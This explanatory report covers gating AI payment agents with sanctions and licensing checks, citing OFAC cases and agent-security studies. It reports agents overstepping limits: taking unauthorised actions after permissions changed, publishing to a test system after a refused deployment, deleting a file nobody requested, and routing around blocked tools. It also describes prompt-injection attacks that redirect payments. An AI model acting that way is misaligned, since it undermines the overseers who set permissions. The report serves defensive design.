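| Grant expires | 7 December 2026, 2:05 p.m. |
| Used | No |

The order system accepts the sale a at time t only if

g.action = a, g.version = V(t), t < g.expires, and g.used = no

where g is the grant and V(t) is the registry's current version. *Loop Engineering* (2026) sets out a similar test for human approvals of software changes, where an approval becomes invalid as soon as the code changes.

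Each condition prevents a different error. If the agent raises the order to 300 boxes, the action no longer matches. If the registry publishes version 4119 at 2:02 p.m., the gate must look up the pharmacy again, since the new version may suspend the pharmacy. If the order system times out and the agent retries, the "used" field prevents a second sale. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) adds a safeguard for retries, in which a repeated request for the same confirmed action returns the existing grant instead of creating a new one.

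The grant must not outlast the licence, so if the licence ends at midnight and the check happens at 11:58 p.m., the grant should last two minutes, not five. If the registry publishes a new version every few seconds, the company can tie the grant to the version of the pharmacy's entry, so that changes to other entries don't invalidate the grant.

The gate also has to find a single licence that meets every condition. Suppose the pharmacy has an active licence for ordinary medicines and a suspended one for controlled drugs. If a program checks separately for an active licence and a licence for controlled drugs, both checks will correctly pass and the program will allow an unlawful sale. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this evidence pooling and prevents it by requiring every piece of evidence to belong to the same justification.

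For limits on totals, the gate must also reserve the amount as part of the approval. *Provable Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent with $5,000 left of its monthly limit when two $4,000 payments arrive at the same moment. If the gate checks both before deducting either, both pass. The protocol in the example uses a ledger to make the reservation, so only one payment can succeed. An exporter needs the same arrangement for the yearly cap on shipments of limited value.

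### The gap between check and action

Facts can change between the check and the action, causing what programmers call time-of-check to time-of-use failures. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the agent's action went beyond what the user had approved. In the other 5, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the script the user had agreed to run.

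Santos-Grueiro also changed permissions while agents were working. When they weren't notified, all five models usually took unauthorised actions to finish their tasks, even when they could have looked up the change. Prompt notices prevented nearly all of these actions for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma. A company therefore can't rely on the agent to recheck its permissions.

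The final check works best in the service that carries out the action, as part of the same operation. In a coding test, Santos-Grueiro revoked permission to publish to a live system 12 times. A service that checked only the code published all 12 changes, while one that checked the permission published none. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agent continued its work after the refusal by publishing to a test system where it had permission.

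If the agent calls one tool to screen and another to pay, the company can replace them with a single tool that does both. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes fusing tools this way, which removes the time the model spends thinking between the calls.

Some gap remains between the check and the payment if one organisation keeps the list and another moves the money. Santos-Grueiro's system handles this with a short reservation that the approval service issues and the payment uses up. This works for a company's own approvals but not for OFAC's sanctions list, because OFAC doesn't delay a listing while a payment finishes.

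Any gap between the check and the payment adds to the freshness lag. Suppose a company makes two payments a day to a supplier, and each waits 12 hours for an overnight batch. When a sanctions listing of that supplier takes effect, an average of one payment will have passed the check but not yet gone out. With a five-minute gap the average is 0.007, and with a one-second gap it is 0.00002. Scheduled payments are the worst case, so the company should check them again on the day they go out and choose a bank that lets it cancel them until then.

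### More answers than yes and no

A sanctions check needs more outcomes than "allow" and "refuse", because some funds must be frozen. According to OFAC, a bank must freeze a customer's transfer to a blocked person, but if the customer only asks whether such a transfer is possible, the bank can answer that it's illegal. If a blocked person applies for an account and sends a deposit, the bank must decline the application but freeze the deposit.

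The gate therefore has to distinguish questions from instructions and check whether the company already holds the money. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) lists five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask for further approval and defer. None of them freezes a deposit, so a company would have to add that. The company should also be careful with "modify", because changing a payee or an amount creates a new action that needs its own check.

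### Outages and delay

A compulsory check stops the agent's work whenever the check can't run. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a gate that refuses an action if the rules are unavailable or the agent's credentials have expired. *CATP* (2026) requires its gate to hold back an action if it can't save a record of the decision. Both requirements are sensible, but each adds something that can fail. If a gate depends on four services that each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, it will be unavailable for about 35 hours a year.

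| Response to an outage | What happens | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | The action fails, and the agent has to propose it again | Late payments, and an agent that looks for another route |
| Queue | The action waits until the check can run | A backlog, and actions that are no longer wanted |
| Use a dated copy | The gate checks against the last good copy of the list | Changes since the copy was made |

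If an agent makes 200 payments an hour, a three-hour outage affects 600 payments. Most invoices can wait that long, so queueing the payments is usually the best choice. The gate must run the full check when each payment leaves the queue, and the company should set a time after which a queued payment needs new approval.

Checking urgent payments against a dated copy of the sanctions list makes sense if the copy is only hours old. At the UK's 2026 rate of adding names, the chance that new ones are added during a random three-hour outage is about 1 percent, or about 5 percent if the government publishes only in office hours and the outage falls within them. The new names would matter only if they included one of the company's payees. After three days, the chance of having missed new names is more than a quarter.

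During an outage, a reasonable rule is to let the gate use a copy up to a few hours old for established suppliers and queue everything else. A match on the old copy should still stop a payment, because the party is probably still listed. For the morphine sale, the wholesaler should wait for the registry, since an old copy would show a newly suspended pharmacy as active. The company should write these rules into the gate in advance, so that an agent under pressure to finish its task doesn't choose how to handle the outage.

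The check's logic takes almost no time when everything works. FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds with 32 agents running at once, or 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent's side. Santos-Grueiro's gate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds. Comparing names takes longer: at the speed Allen and Hatfield measured for letter-based methods, checking one payee against 7,000 list entries would take about 0.12 seconds, which is negligible for an invoice.

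Human review causes the main delays. If an agent makes 200 payments an hour and 2 percent of them raise alerts that each take 15 minutes to review, the reviewers have an hour of work for every hour the agent runs. The company can reduce this work by reusing an earlier clearance as long as neither the payee's details nor the list entry has changed.

### A freight forwarder that checked too late

A gate also has to cover the right actions. In October 2026, Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, a small freight forwarder in California, agreed to pay $175,015 over a machine worth $5,950. The settlement covered four apparent sanctions violations and six apparent failures to answer an OFAC subpoena fully, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026). Mr. Sanctions' *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

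| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 May 2023 | OFAC lists Youli, a Chinese machinery supplier, with its phone number and email address |
| August 2023 | A US company hires Pegasus to arrange the shipment of a packing machine from Youli |
| 12 September | Pegasus sends shipping instructions to an email address in Youli's list entry |
| On or after 28 September | Pegasus pays a Chinese shipping agent $146.33 to move the machine |
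| 3 November | US customs detains the machine and names OFAC as the responsible agency |
| About a week later | Pegasus pays $1,463.55 in import duties and fees |
| 6 December | Customs seizes the machine |

Pegasus didn't screen the supplier, Youli, until just before the machine left China, and by then Pegasus had already broken the rules. Its written procedure didn't specify when to screen. Youli had also changed its name since the listing, and an employee searched only for the new name, although company policy required checking phone numbers and email addresses too. Both were in the shipping documents or emails and matched the list.

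A fresher list would not have helped, because the listing was more than three months old. The goods did not look suspicious either, as OFAC found that the buyer wanted the machine for legitimate business. A gate that ran only on payments would have been too late for the September email. It might also have cleared the payment to the shipping agent, because the payee was the agent, not Youli. The gate should therefore check every party to the transaction, with all their identifiers, before the company sends its first instruction.

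It should check again at each later step and whenever new information arrives. If an agent had been handling this shipment, the customs notice should have led it to suspend all further action, including paying duties.

Refunds need the check as well. SkyGeek, a US supplier of aviation products, settled with OFAC over six apparent violations, two of which were attempted refunds to sanctioned companies in the United Arab Emirates, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2024). A company that runs the check before payments and shipments but treats refunds as customer service could still send money to a sanctioned party.

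## Withstanding attempts to get round the rules

A check that works for honest suppliers may fail when someone is trying to get past it. A restricted party can hide who it is, and an outsider can plant instructions in the documents an agent reads. The agent may also reach a forbidden result by another route because it is trying to finish its task. Each threat needs its own defence, since a sanctions check, for example, won't stop a thief who isn't on any sanctions list.

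### Restricted parties in disguise

Respelled names are the most familiar disguise, and how many the company catches depends on its name matching. Changes of ownership are harder to spot because the new paperwork can be genuine. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes a company under sanctions for drug trafficking that reincorporated under a new name, with new owners on paper, and continued the same business. In another example, an oligarch transferred a private jet to a trust for his wife but kept using it.

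In such cases the blocked person still has an interest in the property, so the property stays blocked. The 50 percent calculation therefore can't always show whether a company is blocked. In the earlier example, B sold one percentage point of company Y, bringing the blocked owners' total down to 49 percent. If B sold that share to a relative for a token sum and still controls it, the sale may be a sham and Y may still be blocked. The law firm Davis Polk says the guidance erodes the "bright line" between ownership and control.

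OFAC lists seven warning signs:

- a price or terms that make no commercial sense
- a transfer to family or close associates
- no clear purpose
- a needlessly complex structure in higher-risk jurisdictions
- continued involvement of the blocked person
- a transfer close to the date of the sanctions
- evasive answers to questions

No sign is conclusive, even combined with others. A program can check some of them, such as the date of a transfer, but only if it has a record of the former owners. The company should therefore keep old ownership records when it loads new ones.

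OFAC recommends this kind of review when there is information that a blocked person once had an interest in the property, but says it does not seek to disturb legitimate dealings in good faith. A gate can do the same by referring a payee to a human reviewer if a former owner is blocked, and not referring payees because of other share sales.

A sanctioned party can easily get round a hard-coded list of names by using a new one. A model that has memorised names through fine-tuning has the same weakness. A screening tool can also search aliases, owners and phone numbers, but it can't find a connection that is missing from its data. The U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions on over two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and key staff in a single action, according to its *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks*. A front company can do business for years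 before it appears on a list.

Retrieval helps here because it can give a model OFAC's warning signs alongside the supplier's documents. The model should be able to refer a case to a person but not clear the case itself, since the restricted party may have written some of those documents.

### Banks along the payment route

Sanctions can also affect a payment because of a bank it passes through. International payments often use correspondent accounts, which one bank holds at another. On 5 October 2026, OFAC warned foreign banks that they risked sanctions if they kept doing business with Iran or its financial sector. Banks that deal with sanctioned Iranian banks could be targeted "at any time without advance notification", according to the alert quoted in Israel National News' *US Treasury warns foreign banks* (2026).

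In an answer updated the same day, OFAC explains where these restrictions will appear. If the Treasury bars a foreign bank from having US correspondent accounts, it adds the bank to a separate list, the CAPTA List. If it only imposes strict conditions on the accounts, it publishes an order or regulation in the Federal Register. A company that loads only the SDN List could miss both kinds of restriction.

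These restrictions apply to the banks' accounts but also affect companies that send payments. PYMNTS points out in *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026) that a payment to a supplier with no sanctions problems can fail because of a bank several steps away that the company never chose.

Some restrictions cover only part of a bank. In August 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network proposed cutting off the United Arab Emirates operations of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank, from US correspondent accounts. US banks would also have to take reasonable steps not to process foreign banks' transactions that involve these operations. The Treasury estimates that the operations handled about $1.8 billion for more than a hundred companies with suspected Iranian ties, according to Willkie's *FinCEN and OFAC target Banque Misr UAE* (2026). The Treasury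 states that the proposal does not apply to Banque Misr in any other country. A program that matched only the bank's name would therefore stop too many payments. The standard bank identifier code includes a two-letter country code, which can help tell the operations apart.

The gate should check every bank named in the payment instruction. It can't check intermediaries that the sending bank chooses later, so the company may need to ask its bank about the route. If a bank rejects a payment, the agent should not try another bank until the gate has checked the new route and a person has approved it.

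Incoming payments need a similar check. Between 2018 and 2022, the sports school IMG Academy enrolled children whose parents were on the SDN List. Unlisted third parties in Mexico often paid the tuition, according to National Law Review. OFAC found 89 apparent violations, 83 of them payments. Basic screening would have caught the problem, because the parents' names matched the list and the school invoiced them directly, but a program that screened only the payer could have missed it.

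### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS, their compiler for written policies, on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. They paired each of 16 ordinary tasks with each of 9 planted instructions, such as an order to send money to the attacker. The agent, which used the model gemma-4-26B, attempted each of the 144 combinations twice and each ordinary task three times with no attack.

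In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The file also contains a message, written as if by the user, with an instruction to make a different payment first. The agent tried to send $50 to the attacker's account. The gate blocked the payment because the user had never mentioned that account and it did not appear in the transaction history.

The table compares the gate with other defences. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, while a tool filter removes tools that the task doesn't seem to need.

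| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Spotlighting | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Tool filter | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS gate | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Spotlighting and repeating the user's request add little overhead, but they depend on the model to resist the attack. Progent is stricter because a program enforces a set of permissions, which a language model writes for each task based on the user's request.

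Of the 16 successful attacks on Progent, 9 occurred in a task in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month", 3 in the task with the bill in a file, and 4 in refund tasks. None of these requests named the recipient's account, so permissions based on the request couldn't specify it. The gate's rule comes from a written banking policy and applies however the user phrases the request.

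The comparison somewhat favours NOMOS. Yu and colleagues work for Corners, which developed it, and they wrote the banking policy themselves because AgentDojo doesn't have one. They revised it after it blocked ordinary tasks. They also tested only Progent's automatic version, for which Progent's developers reported a 1.0 percent attack success rate across AgentDojo, compared with 0 percent with handwritten permissions. With only 16 ordinary tasks, chance could explain both the 8.3-point difference between the gate and Progent when there was no attack and the 8.3-point drop compared with having no defence.

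### Why one rule stops many attacks

If N is the set of accounts the user has named and H is the set of accounts in the transaction history, the gate allows a payment to account x only if

x ∈ N ∪ H

Seven of the nine planted instructions need a payment to the attacker's account. The rule checks only where the account number came from, whatever the wording, amount or excuse. A second rule, which checks who supplied a new password, covers the eighth instruction. The ninth would redirect a scheduled payment, and the gate refuses it because the user didn't ask for any change.

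The attacks fooled the agent into attempting the attacker's action in 122 of the 288 cases. The gate refused every attempt, so no attack succeeded.

Yu and colleagues also tested planted messages that claimed the user had approved the payment or that the payee was already known. These attacks succeeded in 34.7 percent of cases without the gate and in none of 144 with it. The gate takes facts only from the user's own messages and from fields in tool results, so a claim in a document has no effect. But the researchers wrote these attacks themselves, and an independent attacker might find one they missed.

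The gate did not stop every payment that an attack caused. In 8 of the 288 cases, the agent sent money to someone already in the transaction history. Most of these payments came from an instruction that mentioned someone the user had recently had dinner with, and the agent paid that person. AgentDojo doesn't count this as a successful attack because the attacker's goal wasn't met, but the user still lost money. With another model, Llama-3.3-70B, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 cases, and the payments totaled $41,250.

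To close this gap, the company could require each payment to match the payee and amount in a specific request or approved invoice. Yu and colleagues did not test such a rule. They warn that an outsider who can get an entry into the transaction history, for instance by sending an unsolicited payment, might become a "known" payee. AgentDojo's attacks can't do this, so the results don't measure how well the gate would block such an attack.

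An agent that pays invoices needs a stricter version of H. The gate refused the legitimate payment in the bill task as well, because the account number appeared only in the bill. Account numbers often appear only in the invoice, too. The company can replace H with a register of suppliers' bank details that the agent can't edit. A person should confirm any new or changed details with the supplier, using contact details that didn't come from the invoice.

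This rule doesn't replace the sanctions check, because OFAC may have listed a known supplier since the last payment.

Retrieval is vulnerable to planted instructions because the model receives them in the same input as the rules. Fine-tuning reduces the problem but does not remove it. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist them, still succeeded 1.9 percent of the time on the AgentDojo benchmark, according to Yu and colleagues. Planted text can also lead an agent to skip a screening tool if calling it is optional. Persuasion does not work on hard-coded filters and compulsory checks, but they stop only the actions their rules cover.

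### An agent that finds another route

An agent can get round a rule without any attacker. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests on office tasks, the user asked the agent to delete file 11 and the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which neither the user's request nor the planted instructions called for. Similarly, a purchasing agent that can't pay a supplier by bank transfer might try a company card, or write a script that contacts the bank directly. A gate that checks only the payment tool would miss the script's request.

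*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces rules in the operating system, which handles every program start, file change and network connection. The system attaches labels to programs and files and passes them on as data moves. If a program reads a confidential file, it gets that file's label, and the system can then stop it from connecting to the internet. Rules can also depend on order, such as "don't commit code unless the tests have passed since the last edit". An equivalent rule for payments would be "don't pay unless screening has cleared the payee since the last change to its details".

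The researchers tested 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects. For each rule, they used an AI agent to generate five sequences of actions, giving 190 in total. Two of the five followed the rule, though one of them looked like a violation. The other three broke it in different ways:

- directly, through a tool call
- through a script
- through a file or command that looked harmless

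The tested agent then continued for up to five steps, and a language model judged the outcome. A violation counted as resolved only if the agent returned to following the rule.

| Method | Violations resolved, of 114 | Lawful sequences wrongly disrupted, of 76 | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model reviews each tool call | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
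| FIDES, which tracks data between tools | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

The three methods that monitor tool calls did barely better overall than a system that never intervened, which would score 40 percent by getting the 76 lawful sequences right. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the hidden ones. The ranking was the same with a second model.

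Without explanations, ActPlane detected 75 percent of violations, but the agent then complied in only 31 percent of those cases. With an explanation of which rule applied and what to do next, the agent complied in 98 percent. But wrongful disruptions rose from 1 to 18, and 17 of them came from rules that were too broad.

ActPlane still failed to resolve 28 violations. After the researchers showed the rule-writing agent these failures and let it revise the rules once, ActPlane caught 26 of them. Because the revised rules were tested on the same cases, the result doesn't show how well they would handle new ones.

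A rule in ActPlane can warn, end a program after it acts, or block the action in advance. A sanctions rule has to block in advance, but 66 percent of the rule clauses the researchers generated from 607 policies only warn.

The operating system can identify which program is connecting to the bank, but it generally can't read the payee's name in an encrypted message. In a separate test of 361 office tasks, agents behaved unsafely in 106 without ActPlane, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. Some of the remaining 28 involved uploads or database changes inside another service, which ActPlane couldn't monitor. ActPlane also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it.

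For payments, the company can combine the two levels. The operating system allows only the gate to connect to the bank, and the gate checks the payee. The gate should also be the only program with the bank password, so that a script on another computer can't pay either. ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9 percent with 32 rules loaded, so the slowdown is not a good reason to leave it out.

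Retrieval or fine-tuning alone does not stop an agent from finding another way to take a prohibited action. A hard-coded filter blocks only the forms of an action its programmer anticipated. A compulsory screening tool works only if it covers every way of moving money, including cards and refunds.

### Tampering with the rules

An attacker who can delete a name from the company's copy of a sanctions list doesn't need to deceive the agent. A checksum published beside the file may not reveal the change, because someone who can replace the file may be able to replace the checksum too.

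A digital signature gives better protection. The publisher creates it from the file with a private key, and the company verifies it with the matching public key, which it should obtain separately. Without the private key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. But an old file keeps its valid signature, so the loader should also reject any version older than the one in use. If a publisher doesn't sign its files, the company can sign each version after approving it and have the gate reject unsigned ones. This protects the file only after approval.

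The company needs an independent copy to detect changes made earlier. The Federal Register also prints names that OFAC has added to the SDN List, as in a notice published on 11 May (OFAC, 2026). The Register lags behind OFAC's website, so the company can't use it to confirm this morning's additions. The company can use it to find older names that are missing from its own copy, but then has to check whether OFAC removed them. A second data supplier can help with recent changes if it collects them separately from the first.

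If two current copies L₁ and L₂ of a sanctions list disagree, the gate should block anyone on either. With two copies R₁ and R₂ of a licensing registry, it should accept only permissions found in both:

blocked = L₁ ∪ L₂

permitted = R₁ ∩ R₂

An attacker then has to alter both copies to get a forbidden party through. Altering one is still enough to make the gate refuse a lawful supplier, so any disagreement between the copies should raise an alarm.

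The agent should not be able to edit the rules either. ActPlane loads the most important rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions later but can't remove or weaken those rules. NOMOS repeats most of its structural checks whenever it loads a set of rules. These checks can catch a rule that can't work, but they can't detect that someone has deleted a rule, so the company should also compare the loaded rules with the approved version.

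With retrieval, a forged licence in the document collection could also lead the model to treat a prohibited payment as legal. The software that loads documents should accept official rules only from named publishers. Tampering with a fine-tuned model is harder to detect, because nobody can compare its weights with an official list line by line. A screening tool is easier to check, but a company that relies on a single provider also relies on that provider's security.

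### How much legitimate work to refuse

Yu and colleagues tested similar rules in AgentDojo's three other areas. Stopping attacks cost much more in some areas than in others.

| Area | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
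| Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In the Slack tasks, the agent often has to open a link or message a channel that it finds in someone else's message. Planted instructions involve the same kind of action, so a rule that allows only targets the user has named blocks legitimate tasks as well as attacks. In the banking tasks, by contrast, the user usually names the payee or has paid it before. Four of the five successful attacks on travel tasks only needed the agent to recommend a hotel in its answer, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

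These figures probably overstate the cost to a company with reviewers, because AgentDojo has nobody to approve a new payee. A company can refer doubtful payments to a person. Suppose p is the probability that a change of bank details is fraudulent, L is the amount the company would lose and c is the cost of phoning the supplier. If a call would reveal the fraud, it's worth making when

p × L > c

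A $15 call to verify a supplier's new bank details before paying a $20,000 invoice is worth its cost if more than about 1 in 1,300 such changes is fraudulent. Refusing every change would cost far more, since most suppliers who change banks are honest. The same calculation can't justify an unlicensed payment to a party that the company has confirmed is blocked, because the ban on such payments is a hard constraint.

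## Keeping records from which a decision can be replayed

Some forbidden payments will get past every check, and an auditor will typically ask why the system allowed a particular one under the rules as the company knew them on the day of the payment. The company can answer by replaying the decision, which means running the same check again on the same facts with the same version of the rules. It can do this only if the gate saved the check, the facts and the version of the rules at the time.

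### What to record

Suppose the agent in the Dubai example paid the trader on 10 September 2026, the day of OFAC's new listings. The gate might have saved a record like this fictional one:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | No. 20931, 10 September 2026, 11:05 a.m. Eastern time |
| Action | Pay $18,400 to Mansur Trading, Dubai, for invoice 8823, to the account in supplier record 512 |
| Payee's owner | Abdurrahman Mansur, 100 percent, from a company register extract of 14 August 2026 |
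| Sanctions list | SDN List as loaded on 9 September at 6 p.m., with the file's checksum |
| Rules | Ownership rule, version 4; name-matching code, version 12; alert threshold 85 |
| Highest match scores | Company 58, owner 71 |
| Licence relied on | None |
| Outcome | Allowed, no alert |
| Approver | J. Ortiz, purchasing manager, approved the invoice on 3 September; nobody reviewed the screening |
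| Agent | Model version, the text it received, the tool call it produced |
| Payment | Bank reference, sent at 11:05 a.m. |

The record should include the source of each fact, because an owner's name from a company register is better evidence than one from the trader's own email. The gate should save the record before it releases the payment. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps could leave a payment with no record to explain it.

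The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets similar logging requirements for certain biometric systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, their logs must include at least the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A sanctions log also has to include searches that found nothing, since a missed party produces no match.

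Storage is not a serious obstacle. An agent that makes 200 payments an hour around the clock produces about 17.5 million records in ten years, or 350 gigabytes at 20 kilobytes each. The company can save each version of the list once and have the records refer to it.

### Two replays of one payment

The company should replay a disputed decision twice. The first replay uses the rules the company had at the time, and the second uses the rules that were legally in force. With the four dates in each rule record, a program can select both sets for any time t:

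known at t: received ≤ t, and in force from ≤ t < in force until

in force at t: in force from ≤ t < in force until

For the first set, the program has to use the dates the company had at t, because an agency may have changed an expiry date since then.

Suppose OFAC's listing of Abdurrahman Mansur took effect at 10:20 a.m., and the company loaded the new list at 6 p.m. The first replay allows the payment, as the gate did. In the second, the owner's name scores 100, the trading company is also blocked under the 50 Percent Rule, and the program refuses the payment. The payment was unlawful, but the gate worked correctly with the list it had. The daily refresh was at fault, since a refresh at 11 a.m. would have stopped the payment.

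Other combinations point to other faults:

| What the system did | Replay with the rules it had | Replay with the rules in force | Where to look first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid | Allow | Refuse | Late rule data |
| Paid | Refuse | Refuse | A gate that failed, or a payment that bypassed it |
| Refused | Refuse | Allow | A delisting or licence that arrived late |
| Paid, but the payee was restricted | Allow | Allow | Wrong facts, or name matching |

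The result in the last row could still be wrong, because both replays use the recorded facts and the same matching code and would repeat any mistake in either. If OFAC had spelled the owner's name Abd al-Rahman Mansur, the name would have scored 84.2, below the threshold of 85, and both replays would have allowed the payment. The investigator therefore also needs to run the check with corrected facts and a lower threshold.

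The company is liable for the Dubai payment whichever fault caused it, but this record could help reduce the penalty. It shows that the payment went out 45 minutes after the listing and before the company had the new list. If the first replay had returned "refuse", the record would have shown that the company already had the information it needed to stop the payment.

### What each design can repeat

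| Design | Repeating the original decision | Replaying it with the rules in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-coded filter | Exact, with the old code and data | Yes |
| Screening tool | Exact, if its operator keeps old code and data | Yes, on the same condition |
| Retrieval | The text is on file, but the model's answer may vary | Yes, by supplying different passages, but the answer may vary |
| Fine-tuning | Possible if the company keeps the old weights, but the answer may vary | Only by training another model |

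For a hard-coded filter, "the old code" includes the libraries it uses and the way it cleans up names. A change in how the program handles a hyphen can raise an alert on a name that used to pass. A company that buys screening should ask its provider to keep old versions available for replays. If the provider refuses, the company can at least save the full response to each search, though it then can't test what a different list would have produced.

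With retrieval, the company can prove which version of a licence the model received, but not that the licence decided the outcome. The company can test this by running the case many times with and without the licence. If the agent proposes the payment in 19 of 20 runs with the licence and 18 of 20 without it, the licence probably made little difference.

Fine-tuning is the hardest design to audit because the weights contain no separate rule that a reviewer could read, date or replace with the version in force. The company can keep the training examples and the training date, but these show only what developers tried to teach the model.

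A model may not give the same answer again, even to an exact copy of the input. Huyut used settings meant to make the models' answers repeatable, but warns that a hosted service can change its model versions. The company should therefore save the answer itself. This matters less with a hard-coded gate, because the auditor can replay the gate's decision without reproducing whatever led the agent to propose the payment.

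### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Asking the model to explain each decision seems like an easy way to produce an audit trail. In Huyut's test, all three models described the birth-date comparison correctly in at least 98.3 percent of alerts, and their decisions followed their own assessments in at least 98.6 percent.

In one model, the few decisions that contradicted its own assessment caused 17 of the 24 misses. An auditor who read a random 100 of its explanations would probably have found at most one or two contradictions, and might have approved the system.

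An explanation can also be accurate and consistent with the decision without being the reason for it. The model generates both as text, and nothing forces the decision to depend on the facts the explanation mentions. By contrast, when a program compares a score with a threshold, the comparison determines the result.

The model's explanations are still worth saving, particularly if they name the clause it applied, because a reviewer can then look up that clause. The log should keep them separate from the facts that the gate looked up itself, so that nobody later mistakes an explanation for evidence.

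### Making changes to the log detectable

An employee who caused a forbidden payment may want to alter the record of it afterwards. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source gate with a log designed to reveal such changes. The gate intercepts each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, then records the decision and the details of any review.

The log is a hash chain. A hash is a kind of checksum, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different one. AEGIS computes the hash of record n from that record and the previous hash:

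hₙ = SHA-256(recordₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here ‖ means joining the two pieces of data, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes the owner's score in record 20931 from 71 to 17, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. AEGIS also signs each record with the agent's private key, so an outsider can't hide the change just by recomputing the chain.

Someone who has the key can still alter records and recompute the hashes. Deleting the newest records is even easier, because the remaining chain is still valid. The company can guard against both by sending the latest hash every hour to an outside party, such as its auditor. Any later change to the records covered by that hash will then conflict with the auditor's copy.

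A hash chain also can't show that a record was true when the gate wrote it, or that every payment has a record. AEGIS doesn't record calls that bypass its software. The company should compare the log with its bank statements every day and investigate any payment without a record.

Yuan and colleagues tested how well AEGIS blocks attacks but didn't report any attempts to falsify its log. AEGIS stopped all 48 attacks in a set they compiled and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The attacks used methods such as malicious database commands and hidden instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how well AEGIS would handle sanctions checks. AEGIS also allows only five minutes for human review, which is too short if an alert takes 15 minutes to assess.

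### Recording who approved each rule

A decision record that refers to "ownership rule, version 4" is useful only if the company can find out who wrote that version and why. *AGENT GYM*, by Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) at Google Cloud, describes a system that keeps this history. The system corrects known mistakes in an existing agent's output, using rules that experts at the company have approved.

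An expert describes a mistake in ordinary language, and a language model proposes a rule to fix it. A program then checks the rule in three steps:

1. It verifies that the rule has the right format.
2. It confirms that the rule applies to the case the expert complained about.
3. It looks for other cases in a sample that the rule would affect by accident, and has the model narrow the rule if it finds any.

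After at most three rounds, the expert sees the rule, with a warning if it still affects other cases. Nothing takes effect without the expert's approval. The system saves each rule with the approver's name, the date, the cases it was meant for and the related section of the company's rulebook. It backs up the whole set of rules before every change, so the company can restore an earlier version.

Code decides whether a rule applies, using 21 kinds of comparison, so this part of a decision can be repeated exactly. Some corrections then use a language model, and the company would have to save their results to replay the decision. The system keeps the agent's original output alongside the corrected one, so an auditor can see whether the agent or the correction caused a mistake.

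For sanctions, each rule would also need its four dates. A second person should approve any rule that permits more than before, as Omran and colleagues recommend in some cases. The system allows old rules to be either switched off or deleted, and the company should switch them off.

Other parts of the design are unsuitable for a hard constraint. A separate component scores each decision against the rules book and labels any score of 80 percent or more "fully compliant". It reports a violation only if three checks in a row find it. If each check independently caught 90 percent of violations, the component would report only 73 percent of them (0.9³). Requiring three detections reduces false alarms in invoice processing, the only area where the researchers have demonstrated the system, but a sanctions check should refer a payment to a person after a single warning.

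### What the law requires

OFAC's 10-year duty to keep records covers both licensed and unlicensed transactions, according to eCFR's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations*. Whoever holds frozen property must keep records of it while it stays frozen and for 10 years afterward. If a company freezes a trader's deposit in 2026 and OFAC delists the trader in 2041, the company must keep the records until 2051.

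OFAC raised its record-keeping period from five years to 10 to match a 2024 law that gave the agency 10 years to start civil cases. The general record-keeping rule doesn't mention match scores or list versions, but a company without them will struggle to explain its decisions to OFAC.

OFAC can demand information under oath before, during or after a transaction. Its definition of a document includes instant messages and metadata, and is broad enough to cover an agent's prompts and logs. When a company freezes property, its report must include the value, the date, a copy of any invoice or payment instruction it received, and the legal authority for the freeze. Under the rules in the eCFR, "SDN" isn't enough to identify that authority, so the decision record should also name the sanctions programme.

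The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation applies to banks and other "obliged entities" from 10 July 2027. It allows them to make decisions with AI on three conditions, set out in Springlex's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024):

- The system uses only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on checking customers.
- Certain decisions are subject to "meaningful human intervention".
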